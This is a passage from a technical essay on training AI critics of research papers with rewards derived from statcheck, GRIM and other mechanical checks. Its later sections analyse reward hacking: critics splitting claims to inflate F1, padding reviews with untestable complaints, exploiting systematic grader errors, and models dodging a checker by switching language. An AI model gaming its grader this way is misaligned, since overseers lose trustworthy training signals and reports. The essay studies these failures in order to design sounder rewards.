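|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Lenient | 34 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 96.0% |
| On | Lenient | 29 | 19 | 5 | 85.3% | 97.1% |
| Off | Strict | 52 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 98.7% |
| On | Strict | 47 | 1 | 5 | 90.4% | 99.8% |

The strict definition also counts as errors a printed "p = .000" (seven results) and a Huynh-Feldt correction reported with uncorrected degrees of freedom (11 results). The last row originally showed five false alarms instead of one. Pleunes noticed the mistake by recalculating the percentages from the counts, and the developers corrected it.

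Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, defends the program by citing its overall accuracy of more than 96%. A reader commenting on the post cites Schmidt's calculations to dispute that this is impressive. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about 651 of the 685 results, or 95%. With the one-tailed option on and the lenient definition, only 29 of statcheck's 48 flags (60.4%) were correct. The commenter adds that if errors are as common among the results statcheck never read as among those it did, the program catches only 51.8% of all errors.

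*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) criticizes how the program reads text. Böschen, who wrote a competing extraction tool, gave statcheck 187 short made-up results. In one test he put each capital and lower-case letter in front of the same numbers, as in "A(12)=.3, p<.05". Statcheck read 46 of the 52 results but handled only three correctly, treating the other 43 as chi-square tests. It made the same mistake with "R2(12)=.3, p<.05", where R² describes how well a model fits. A misreading like this produces a false alarm even if the paper is correct.

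### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The evidence has settled a few of the factual disagreements. Schmidt was right that corrections matter more than the developers first thought, since the validation study found them more common than the developers had estimated. But corrections don't explain why so many papers contain inconsistencies. In articles that the developers selected to study five kinds of correction, statcheck flagged 798 results, and the developers could link only 97 (12%) to a correction.

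Pleunes concludes from this that most of the flags are real mistakes. That conclusion is too strong, because the count leaves out one-tailed tests and misread text.

The share of flags linked to a correction also varied, from 33% for Greenhouse-Geisser to 19% for Huynh-Feldt, 9% for Bonferroni and zero for two others. Corrections cause 12% of the flags overall, which makes little difference to the field-wide estimates the developers were defending but a large difference to the verdict on one result in a study that used Greenhouse-Geisser. Schmidt's worry matters more for a reward, because training labels are verdicts on single results.

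Anyone can repeat Böschen's examples by running statcheck on the same strings. They show which mistakes statcheck can make but not how often it makes them in real papers, where most letters of the alphabet never appear in front of a test result. His tests are consistent with the high specificity in the validation study, which covered only t, F and chi-square tests, but they suggest that specificity may be lower for papers with less common statistics.

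Other disagreements are about what counts as an error. With the one-tailed option on, 60% of the 48 flags are correct under the lenient definition and 98% under the strict one. The difference comes from 18 results whose numbers nobody disputes. The American Psychological Association tells authors to write "p < .001", but every reader understands "p = .000". A corrected p-value printed with uncorrected degrees of freedom may be right, although a reader can't reproduce it from the numbers beside it.

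The two sides also agree on most of what statcheck fails to read. Böschen lists 21 patterns it never detects, and the developers mention several of them on their website. They disagree about whether a tool with these gaps is worth using. Nuijten compares it to her spellchecker, which is useful even though it keeps changing her first name to "Michelle". Böschen argues that a checker that silently skips most possible typing errors shouldn't be called a spellchecker.

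A developer training a critic can avoid part of this argument by giving no verdict on results the program didn't read, instead of counting them as sound. The question of what counts as an error is harder to avoid, and the developer has to settle it before producing any labels. The definition also has to cover results that pass the check. The statcheck manual gives the example "We found a significant difference, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p-value is .054, which rounds to .05, so the program doesn't flag the result. But .054 is above the significance threshold of .05, so a critic could reasonably object to the word "significant".

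### How often a flag is right

Even if everyone agreed on the definition, how far to trust a flag would still depend on the base rate, the share of the checked results that are wrong. If this share is q, then

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × q / (sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q))

The share of the program's flags that are right depends on how common wrong results are. The lowest figures from the validation study are a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 96%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, the program flags about 85 of them and 36 of the 900 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags eight or nine of them and about 40 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 18% of its flags are right.

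Both base rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them. The calculation is slightly pessimistic because its two figures come from different settings. With the option for one-tailed tests off, the figures are 100% and 96.0%, and the share of correct flags is about 74% at the higher base rate and 20% at the lower one. With the option on, the shares are about 77% and 23%.

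The definition of an error has a larger effect than the setting. Under the strict definition and with the setting on, about 85% of flags would be right even if only 1% of results were wrong. But that figure depends on a single false alarm among 633 sound results, and a few more false alarms would lower it substantially.

The true base rate is hard to determine because the published figures count flags, including false alarms. The survey of psychology journals flagged 9.7% of p-values. If the program had a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 96% in that survey, about 7% of the results would actually be wrong.

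The base rate also differs between sources. A flag is less likely to be right on a recent article from either of the two journals where Nuijten and Wicherts saw inconsistencies fall after the journals adopted statcheck. The article's authors may well have seen the flag already and kept the number for a good reason.

For a critic, the relevant base rate is the share of its own claims that are true. The same check is therefore more reliable when the critic picks its targets well than when it claims an error in every result.

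### A procedure for labelling

A flag can get one of three labels: flaw, benign or undecided. A program can do much of the labeling, which takes up to three steps.

The first step is to vary the assumptions behind the check and see whether the mismatch disappears. For the mean of 5.19, the program can try different numbers of questions and participants. Two questions per person don't remove the mismatch, since 290/56 rounds to 5.18 and 291/56 to 5.20, but three do. For the p-value, it can try a one-tailed test and the usual corrections. If no reasonable alternative removes the mismatch, a benign explanation is unlikely.

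An alternative assumption that makes the reported numbers consistent is only a candidate explanation, because some alternative nearly always does. With 28 people, the share of two-decimal endings that a mean can have rises from 28% for one question to about 56% for two, 84% for three and 100% for four, so every mean passes if the program may assume four questions. The scrutiny package's documentation gives another example, an impossible mean of 4.74 for 25 people. Changing either the mean or the sample size by up to five steps gives four combinations that fit, and allowing up to ten steps gives 12.

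The paper therefore has to support the candidate, so the second step is to search the text, the table notes and any supplement or preregistration for that support. This search usually needs a language model, because authors can declare a one-tailed test without using any of statcheck's keywords, for instance by writing that they "tested only for an increase". The model should return the exact passage so that a program can confirm it is in the paper. The passage also has to concern the flagged result, which statcheck's own option doesn't require.

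The explanation then has to reproduce the printed number. If the invented paper declared a one-tailed test but printed p = .020, the declaration would not explain the discrepancy, because the one-tailed value is .039. If the passage applies and the number matches, the label is "benign".

If the search finds nothing, the third step is to repeat the check with a second method. A different program can extract the numbers again, or the authors' code can show which test they ran. Suppose two checks each have a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 96%, and their mistakes are independent. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of a real error is 18% if one check flags a result and rises to about 82% if the second flags it too.

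It is a strong assumption that two programs err independently. If both treat every test as two-tailed, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement adds nothing. A second program is useful if it tends to fail for other reasons. Under the strict definition and with the one-tailed option off, all eight of statcheck's false alarms came from one-tailed tests, while those of Pleunes's language-model script came mostly from miscopied signs. Both programs can still misread the same badly converted PDF, so at least one should read a different version of the article if there is one.

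A claim is labeled a "flaw" if the mismatch remains after all three steps and the materials are complete enough to contain an explanation if one existed. Otherwise it stays undecided, which will often happen when the data are restricted, the supplement is missing, or the two methods disagree. It also happens when an innocent explanation fits the numbers but the paper neither confirms nor excludes it, such as unequal groups in a paper that gives only the total number of participants. Asking the authors could settle many of these cases, but Brown and Heathers got usable answers for fewer than half of the articles they asked about.

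In the invented paper, the procedure labels two claims about the excluded participant differently. The code's output gives 53 degrees of freedom, while the paper gives 54. No choice of test or scale removes this mismatch, and counting the rows of data that enter the test confirms that 55 people remain. The error in the printed degrees of freedom is therefore a flaw, whatever the authors wrote elsewhere. The claim that they never disclosed the exclusion stays undecided until someone searches the supplement.

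## Turning check results into a reward for the critic

A program could label papers without a critic by running statcheck, GRIM and each paper's own code, checking for benign explanations and listing the confirmed flaws. It is therefore fair to ask why anyone would train a language model to find the same flaws.

For some checks, there is no good reason to train a critic. If a paper prints its tests in APA format, running statcheck takes less compute and is more reliable than training a model to imitate it. Training makes more sense when a check can't run unaided, or can't run at all on the papers the critic will later read.

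### What a critic could add

A program can test the effect of the invented paper's exclusion rule only after someone has found the rule in the code. A critic could find that line and propose the check. To teach this, the training task must require the critic to name both the line and the check, and give no reward for a general suspicion that the code contains an error.

A critic could also judge whether a check's assumptions hold. For GRIM's false alarm about the mean of 5.19, the deciding evidence is in the methods section. A critic will learn to look there only if the training papers include benign discrepancies and the reward counts repeating a false alarm as a mistake. If every alarm in the training set points to a real flaw, the critic can earn the full reward by repeating the alarms.

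The critic can also be trained to review papers released without code. During training, the program that scores the critic (the grader) can use code and data that the critic never sees. The critic learns to find flaws from the text, and the grader checks them by running the analysis. This works only for flaws that leave a trace in the text. Nothing in the invented paper's text reveals the exclusion, so a critic that alleged one without seeing the code would be guessing. Rewarding lucky guesses would teach it to allege hidden exclusions everywhere.

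The most ambitious hope is that training on checkable flaws also makes a critic better at finding flaws that no check covers, such as the invented paper's use of a different experimenter for each group. To find out, researchers would have to test the critic on such flaws before and after training.

### One training episode

An episode could go as follows.

1. The critic receives a paper, with or without its code and data. The grader holds the labelled flaws and the stored output of the authors' code.
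2. The critic writes a list of claims in a fixed form. Each claim quotes a passage, names the fault, names a check and states the expected result. One claim about the invented paper would quote "t(54) = 1.80", object to the degrees of freedom, propose counting the people who enter the test, and predict 55 people and 53 degrees of freedom.
3. The grader finds the quoted passage, runs the check or looks up its stored result, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or undecided.
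4. The grader combines the verdicts into one reward for GRPO.

The grader has to take the check's inputs from the paper, or confirm that the paper supports the inputs the critic proposes. Otherwise, the critic could make almost any mean look impossible by running GRIM as if each person had answered only one question.

Most reviewing systems write free text, which is harder to match to a known flaw. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) matches comments to flaws in two stages. A program first checks whether the passage quoted in a comment roughly contains the altered text. A language model then decides whether the comment's explanation identifies the same error. If comments followed a fixed claim form, a program could also do the second stage for many numerical errors by comparing the predicted value with the true one.

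### Precision, recall and F1

A reward based on precision alone encourages a critic to make few claims, because one claim that is almost certainly right scores higher than eight claims of which two are wrong. If the reward is based on recall alone, the critic is encouraged to flag too much. In the survey of psychology journals, a critic that called every p-value inconsistent would have found all the inconsistencies, but its precision would have been only 9.7%, taking statcheck's flags as correct.

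The usual compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. The critic that flags every p-value has an F1 of only 0.18.

*PaperCritic* uses an F1 reward, but language models supply the verdicts. Ryu and colleagues call a review point sound if it relies on correct premises. They call it substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold. For a critique with m points and a paper with n reference points, the two parts of the reward are:

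- precision = (number of points that are both sound and substantive) / m
- recall = (number of reference points that at least one of the critic's points matches) / n

One model judges soundness, and another judges substantiveness and matches the critic's points to the reference criticisms. A point matches only if it makes essentially the same criticism as the reference and is at least as specific, so a vague complaint can't match several detailed ones.

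Ryu and colleagues also trained critics with parts of the reward removed or replaced. The table shows the results on the test papers, in percent. F1 is an average over papers, so it isn't the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Reward during training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No matcher, so precision only | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No soundness judge | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
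| No substantiveness judge | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Only points that match a reference count as right | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

Without the matcher, the critic became precise but found very little. Removing the soundness judge left recall intact, but most of the critic's claims were bad. Both results fit the incentives. Removing the substantiveness judge did the least damage, probably because the reference list contains only substantive points, so the matcher still rewards substance.

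A critic can also game F1 by splitting one flaw into several claims. Suppose a paper has four known flaws, and a critique makes four claims, one of which is right. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25. If the critic splits the correct claim into five, five of its eight claims are right. Precision rises to 0.63, recall stays at 0.25 and F1 rises to 0.36, although the critique identifies no new flaws.

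The formula in *PaperCritic* allows splitting, because it counts each reference once for recall but every good point for precision. Ryu and colleagues identified three recurring styles in the trained critic's reviews, and splitting isn't one of them. A grader can prevent splitting by grouping claims that refer to the same confirmed flaw and counting the group once. Grouping is easier with mechanical checks, because if one correction would resolve two claims, they are usually about the same flaw.

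Papers without known flaws need a separate rule because recall on them is zero divided by zero. If every critique of such a paper scores zero, GRPO gets no training signal from that paper, and the critic never learns to return an empty critique. The grader could start each critique at 1 and subtract for each refuted claim, so an empty critique would score 1.

The alternative to F1 is to add up points for individual claims. If a confirmed claim adds 1 point and a refuted one subtracts c, a claim with probability q of being right has an expected value of q − c × (1 − q). This is positive when q is above c/(1 + c), so the penalty sets how sure the critic should be before making a claim. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 20% for a penalty of 0.25.

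Ryu and colleagues tried a reward of this kind on a version of their critic that writes one point at a time. The reward was −1 for an unsound or repeated point and −0.25 for a sound but insubstantial one. A good point received 1 if it matched a reference that earlier points had not covered, and 0.1 if it matched no reference. Stopping received 1 if the critic had covered every reference, and a penalty of up to 0.5 otherwise. This critic reached an F1 of 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the version with a single reward per review. The two versions also write reviews differently, so the gap may not be due to the rewards alone.

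### Why recall needs a list of known flaws

A grader can measure precision by judging one claim at a time. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many flaws the critic missed, which nobody knows for an ordinary paper. To measure precision, *To Err Is Human* (2025) reviewed all 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. To measure recall, it inserted 90 mistakes into 15 such papers and counted how many the checker found.

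When flaws are planted in a paper, their number is known, so the share a critic finds can be calculated exactly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so they differ in what they catch. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake.

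Planting flaws in a paper can supply labels for flaws that no mechanical check would find. If a sentence is deleted, a program that reads only the altered paper may have no way to tell that it is missing, but the grader can use the original to identify the omission. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and a critic trained on planted flaws might learn to recognise signs of tampering.

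The grader's list will also lack any flaws the paper had before others were planted, so treating every unlisted claim as false would punish the critic for finding them. Precision fell by more than half in the last row of the table above, which suggests how large this effect can be. The grader can often avoid the problem by running a mechanical check on an unlisted claim before scoring it.

The other option is to collect flaws that someone has already reported. Ryu and colleagues gathered an average of about six sound and substantive points per training paper from human reviews and from reviews by GPT-5.2. Across their whole dataset, GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the points labeled sound and substantive, and a closely related model, GPT-5.4, assigned the labels. Recall on this list therefore largely measures whether the critic raises the same concerns as one family of models.

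A program could also build the list by running every available check on each paper. That list would contain only what the checks can find, so a critic could get full marks without mentioning the experimenters.

### Claims that no check can decide

Some claims get no verdict. In the invented paper, these include the claims that the authors never disclosed the exclusion rule and that the two experimenters caused the difference between the groups.

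The grader can give such a claim zero credit. In a reward based on precision or F1, the claim still counts among the critic's claims, so it has the same effect as a false one, and training steers the critic away from questions of design and interpretation. *PaperCritic* works this way. In its dataset, 27.1% of the review points are sound and substantive, 27.9% are sound but not substantive, and 45.0% count as unsound, including 19.1% that the labelling model marked as uncertain. In training too, a point earns credit only if the judge finds its premises correct.

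In a reward that adds up points, a claim given zero credit doesn't lower the total, so the grader would need an explicit penalty to discourage undecidable claims. Since these claims can't add points, even a tiny penalty means the critic scores higher by leaving them out. That may be right for a tool that sends automatic notices to authors, but it seems a poor way to train a reviewer.

Exclusion removes undecided claims from the calculation, so the critic can raise the problem with the experimenters without penalty. But it can also pad its critique with untestable complaints, or reword a doubtful claim until no check applies to it. The "can you" habit of the critic trained by Ryu and colleagues shows how easily wording can shift.

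The last option is to let a language model judge whatever the checks can't decide. The critic then has two sources of reward, and training will favour the one that gives more. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a simple case of this. They asked small language models whether a short program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward of r if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. The answer "correct" earned a reward of b without any check, even if the program was buggy.

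If the model's proposed inputs work with probability p, then "buggy" earns p × r on average on a buggy program. For a group of n answers, the expected push toward "buggy" is

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (p × r − b)

where h is the current probability of that answer. The sign depends on whether p × r exceeds b. The factor h × (1 − h) is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same answer, so a habit is hard to reverse once it has formed. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they note that dividing moves the threshold.

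Their experiments, which covered two code models, a logic task and school mathematics, mostly fit this rule. No run with p × r above b ended with the model giving the unchecked answer nearly every time. Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the models got better at the checked answer during training, which raised p. But too large a reward for the checked answer also did harm. When p × r was three times b, the two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

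For a critic, the unchecked answer could be a claim that only a model judges, or the statement that a paper has no flaws. Suppose a confirmed claim earns a reward of 1 and half of the critic's checkable claims are right. If a judge accepts 80% of its other claims and each accepted claim earns 0.75, the average reward is 0.5 for a checkable claim and 0.6 for an uncheckable one. Training would then favour claims that no check can test. Lowering the reward for accepted claims to 0.5 would reverse this, though the gap would shrink if the critic learned to persuade the judge more often.

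Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the order of training matters. In one logic task, they first trained a model with a generous reward for checked answers, then cut the reward to just below the original threshold. They measured honesty as how often the model gave the checked answer when it was needed. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. A critic has far more than two possible answers, so the exact threshold won't carry over, but the comparison of average rewards should.

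### Scoring two critiques of the invented paper

Suppose two critiques of the invented paper contain the following claims. The grader has the code and data but not the supplement, and its list of known flaws contains only the two that its checks confirmed.

| Claim | Verdict | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The degrees of freedom should be 53, not 54 | Confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| The result isn't significant if the excluded person is included | Confirmed | No | Yes |
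| The authors never disclose the exclusion rule | Undecided | No | Yes |
| The groups may differ because they had different experimenters | Undecided | No | Yes |
| The mean of 5.19 is impossible | Refuted | No | Yes |

Critique A makes one correct claim and misses the more important flaw. Critique B finds both flaws and raises two reasonable concerns, but it also repeats GRIM's false alarm. Their F1 scores depend on how the grader treats the undecided claims.

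| Undecided claims | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Precision 1/1, recall 1/2, F1 0.67 | Precision 2/5, recall 2/2, F1 0.57 |
| Left out | Precision 1/1, recall 1/2, F1 0.67 | Precision 2/3, recall 2/2, F1 0.80 |

If these two critiques formed a GRPO group, the higher-scoring one would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores. Counting undecided claims as wrong would train the critic to write more like A, and leaving them out would train it to write more like B.

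Most readers would probably find B more useful, which is a reason to leave undecided claims out of the score. But that rule is easier to exploit. If B replaced its false claim with "Can the authors explain how they obtained a mean of 5.19?", the grader might find nothing to refute and leave the question out, which would raise B's score to 1.00. Ten more untestable complaints would not lower it.

The fixed claim form helps when a critic rewords a claim. The critic has to name a check and a predicted result, so the grader can run GRIM on the quoted mean however the critic phrases its doubt. A limit on the number of undecided claims per critique would restrict how much the critic can pad its critique with them.

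### How researchers train critics now

*PaperCritic* is the most developed example of a critic trained on the quality of its individual claims. Before reinforcement learning, Ryu and colleagues trained the model to imitate good review points. On their test papers, this raised F1 from 11.2 to 16.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.1.

Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1 on the same papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 39.3, although the critic's margin over DeepSeek could be due to the choice of test papers. GPT-5.4 graded these results, and the soundness judge used in training had learned from GPT-5.4's verdicts, so the critic may have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. The critic still led by 44.4 to 33.3 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading.

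The gains also carried over to other material, which is relevant to the hope that a critic will get better at finding flaws it wasn't trained to find.

| Task | Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from *Nature* and its sister journals | F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code review | F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
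| Feedback on stories | Main problem found | 78.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |

Imitation made the model worse on the three tasks outside science, but reinforcement learning then raised its performance above where it started. Part of the improvement may come from longer answers, since the trained critic wrote about 1,390 tokens per paper on the original test set and the untrained model about 850. In code review, recall nearly doubled, but precision rose only from 7.7% to 8.3%. The reward in these experiments covered every kind of soundness problem. A reward based only on wrong p-values and mismatched code might transfer less well.

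Other systems base the reward on the reviewer's overall rating. In *ReviewRL*, a program scores the rating as exp(−(s − ŝ)²/(2σ²)), where s is the average human rating, ŝ is the model's rating and σ sets the tolerance. With σ = 1, a rating one point off still earns 0.61. Many papers have ratings between 5 and 6, so a model can do fairly well by giving nearly every paper the same rating. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage, the ratings collapsed to around 6. Their final system avoids this with imitation and a more balanced set of papers. Half of its reward comes from a model that compares each review with a reference review.

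*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained an agent that keeps a log of evidence as it reads. A program computes much of the agent's reward, mostly by checking the form of its work. The agent must issue valid commands, cite log entries that exist, read every main section, and include at least one strength and one weakness in its review. The reward also includes agreement with human ratings and a model's judgment of the review's depth and grounding, but none of these parts requires a criticism to be true.

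The agent reported 27% of the errors in a test on 115 papers with one planted logical error each, while the researchers' own version of *ReviewRL* reported 17%. The two systems share a base model and reward functions, so Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the way the agent works. Many of the errors the agent did not report were numerical inconsistencies, and some were in its log but left out of its review. A reward for confirmed flaws would address both problems more directly than a reward for depth.

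*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used correctness as the reward to train a different skill, responding to criticism of one's own answers to science questions. A model earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and 0.6 for keeping a correct one. It loses 1 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller of two models, while rewarding only the final answer helped little. The same scheme could teach a critic to keep a confirmed claim when authors object and to withdraw a refuted one.

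No published critic of research papers appears to get its reward from mechanical checks on the papers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists four systems that use reinforcement learning. Its descriptions of them mention human ratings, the quality of the review and the review's agreement with figures and outside sources, but not mechanical checks.

The nearest examples come from programming, where tests are easy to run. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) tries two rewards for a review comment, one based on its similarity to a human comment and the other on whether the resulting code revision is correct. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a program will pass its tests and to give a short diagnosis. Running the program shows whether the prediction is correct, so no model has to judge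 it, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the diagnosis is right.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to research. A language model plants bugs in working machine-learning projects, for instance in the code that loads data or evaluates a model. The pipeline then removes the planted changes one at a time to find which ones lower the project's results. The model in training has to repair the damaged project without a description of the bugs. The grader reruns the project to see how far its performance has recovered, and a code review guided by the known bugs checks the repair. The pipeline produced 6,674 damaged versions from 222 projects.

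Training on such repairs also helped a 9-billion-parameter model fix ordinary software, raising the share of real bug reports it resolved on one benchmark from 24% to 33%. This model is a repair agent rather than a critic, and every project it receives is broken, so it never has to decide whether something is wrong. Training a critic in the same way would also require undamaged projects, and a paper reporting each project's results, so that the critic could learn when to make no claim.

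## How wrong labels affect training

Even a careful labelling procedure mislabels some claims. A grader may confirm a claim that a p-value is wrong when the p-value is correct, or refute a true claim because a program misread a number. The harm to the critic depends partly on how often this happens, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern the critic can learn.

### A model of the noise

Suppose a claim earns a reward of 1 if a check confirms it and 0 otherwise. Let r be the reward it should earn, which is 1 for a real flaw and 0 for a false claim. The false-positive rate a is the probability that a false claim earns 1, and the false-negative rate b is the probability that a true claim earns 0. On average, a false claim then earns a and a true claim earns 1 − b. One formula gives both values:

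expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

The lowest specificity and sensitivity in statcheck's validation study correspond to a = 0.04 and b = 0.15. At these rates, the average reward is 0.04 for false claims and 0.85 for true claims, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.81.

Solving the formula for r gives a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

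A confirmed claim now earns 0.96/0.81 = 1.185, and an unconfirmed claim earns −0.04/0.81 = −0.049. True claims earn 0.85 × 1.185 − 0.15 × 0.049 = 1 on average, and false claims earn 0.04 × 1.185 − 0.96 × 0.049 = 0. These averages are correct even though individual rewards can still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this adjustment the backward correction.

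The correction becomes unreliable as a + b approaches 1, because the divisor approaches zero. If both rates are 0.45, a confirmed claim earns 5.5 and an unconfirmed one −4.5. True claims still average 1 and false claims 0, but the rewards of false claims now have a standard deviation of about 5, compared with 0.24 before, so training needs far more samples to average out the noise. Small errors in the estimated rates also matter more. Estimating both at 0.47, for example, changes the divisor from 0.10 to 0.06. When a + b equals 1, the check confirms true and false claims equally often, so no formula can use its results to tell them apart.

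Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only b and involves no division. It multiplies the update by b (here 0.15) for a confirmed claim and by b − 1 (here −0.85) for an unconfirmed one. The average weight is zero for true claims and −0.81 for false ones, so the critic learns by becoming less likely to make false claims.

Neither correction has any effect if GRPO then rescales the rewards in the usual way. If four critiques earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.185 and −0.049 give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or stretch that all rewards share. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the rescaling within groups. The corrections can still matter when a critic's reward adds up points from several checks, because checks with different error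 rates need different corrections, which the rescaling doesn't cancel.

### Random and systematic errors

The formula treats every false claim as having the same 4% chance of confirmation. If that were true, the errors would be random, and the average update would still point in the right direction. Before any rescaling, it would be 0.81 times as large as with correct labels, and noisier. The critic would learn more slowly, but more data would help because the errors would average out.

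Statcheck's errors are different because the program always gives the same result the same verdict. All the false alarms behind the 4% were one-tailed tests, results printed as "p = .000", or corrected p-values reported with uncorrected degrees of freedom. The false-positive rate for those three kinds of result was close to 100%.

Errors that depend on a feature of the paper or the claim are systematic. If the grader labels every declared one-tailed test as an error, a critic receives a reward of 1 each time it reports one. It can learn to recognise these tests from the text and report them all. The false-positive rate among its false claims then rises from 4% toward 100%, although the check hasn't changed. Training on more papers would only reinforce this behaviour. The backward correction makes the problem slightly worse by raising the reward for each of these false claims to 1.185.

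### How errors act within a group

GRPO compares critiques of the same paper, so an error matters only if it changes how they compare.

Suppose eight critiques of a paper each make one false claim. With correct labels, they all earn zero and the critic learns nothing from the paper. With random errors at a = 0.04, there is a 28% chance that the check confirms at least one of the claims. If it confirms exactly one, that critique gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare reward, so the update strongly reinforces the false claim. But random errors reward a different kind of claim on each paper, so over many papers these updates largely cancel.

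A systematic labeling error pushes the critic in the same direction every time. If four of the eight critiques report a declared one-tailed test as an error and earn 1, while the other four earn 0, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The same happens on the next paper with such a test. Once all eight critiques report the test, they all earn 1 and their advantages are zero. The paper then gives the critic no further training signal, either to find the paper's real flaws or to stop reporting such tests.

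An error can also affect a whole group, for instance when the stored output for a paper is wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) work out a simple case in which an error inverts every reward in the group, so each advantage A becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A, which has the right sign if p is below one half.

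In another of their cases, all false claims in a group share one possible error and all true claims share another. If only one of the two errors occurs, every reward in the group is the same and the critic learns nothing from that group. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.15, this would happen in about 18% of groups. Both errors would occur in 0.6% of groups, reversing the ranking.

### Experiments with random errors

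Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests. They inverted the test results of whole groups at random and evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with correct tests. Its average score was 0.890 without noise and stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%. The score fell by 2.0 points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

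Errors that inverted single answers seemed to do more harm than errors that inverted whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 without noise. A second model showed the same pattern, but most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The pattern fits the arithmetic above, since an error in a single answer scrambles the ranking within its group.

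Plesner and colleagues drew new label errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they note that this method doesn't represent persistent blind spots. A paper stored with a wrong label would mislead the critic on every pass.

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both corrections brought accuracy close to the level reached with correct rewards. They also tested the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based answer checker, which mostly rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They estimated b by having a small language model re-examine a random sample of the rejected answers. With this correction, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone, rising from 41.1% to 43.1% for the largest model. Using the small model's judgments without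 the correction gave lower accuracy than the checker alone for three of the four models.

In a harder test, the chance of rejecting a correct answer (b) was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, while the chance of accepting a wrong answer (a) was 0.2 for all of them. Training without correction lowered one model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This noise is partly systematic, but the model could not get more wrong answers accepted by changing format. The corrected runs also omit the usual rescaling within groups, which could account for some of the gain.

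### Experiments with systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips rewards at random, for 20% or 50% of right or wrong answers | Mostly slower learning with a similar final level |
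| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting code | Slower learning with a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning because the models found ways around them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models recovered their accuracy, but their behaviour had changed in unwanted ways.

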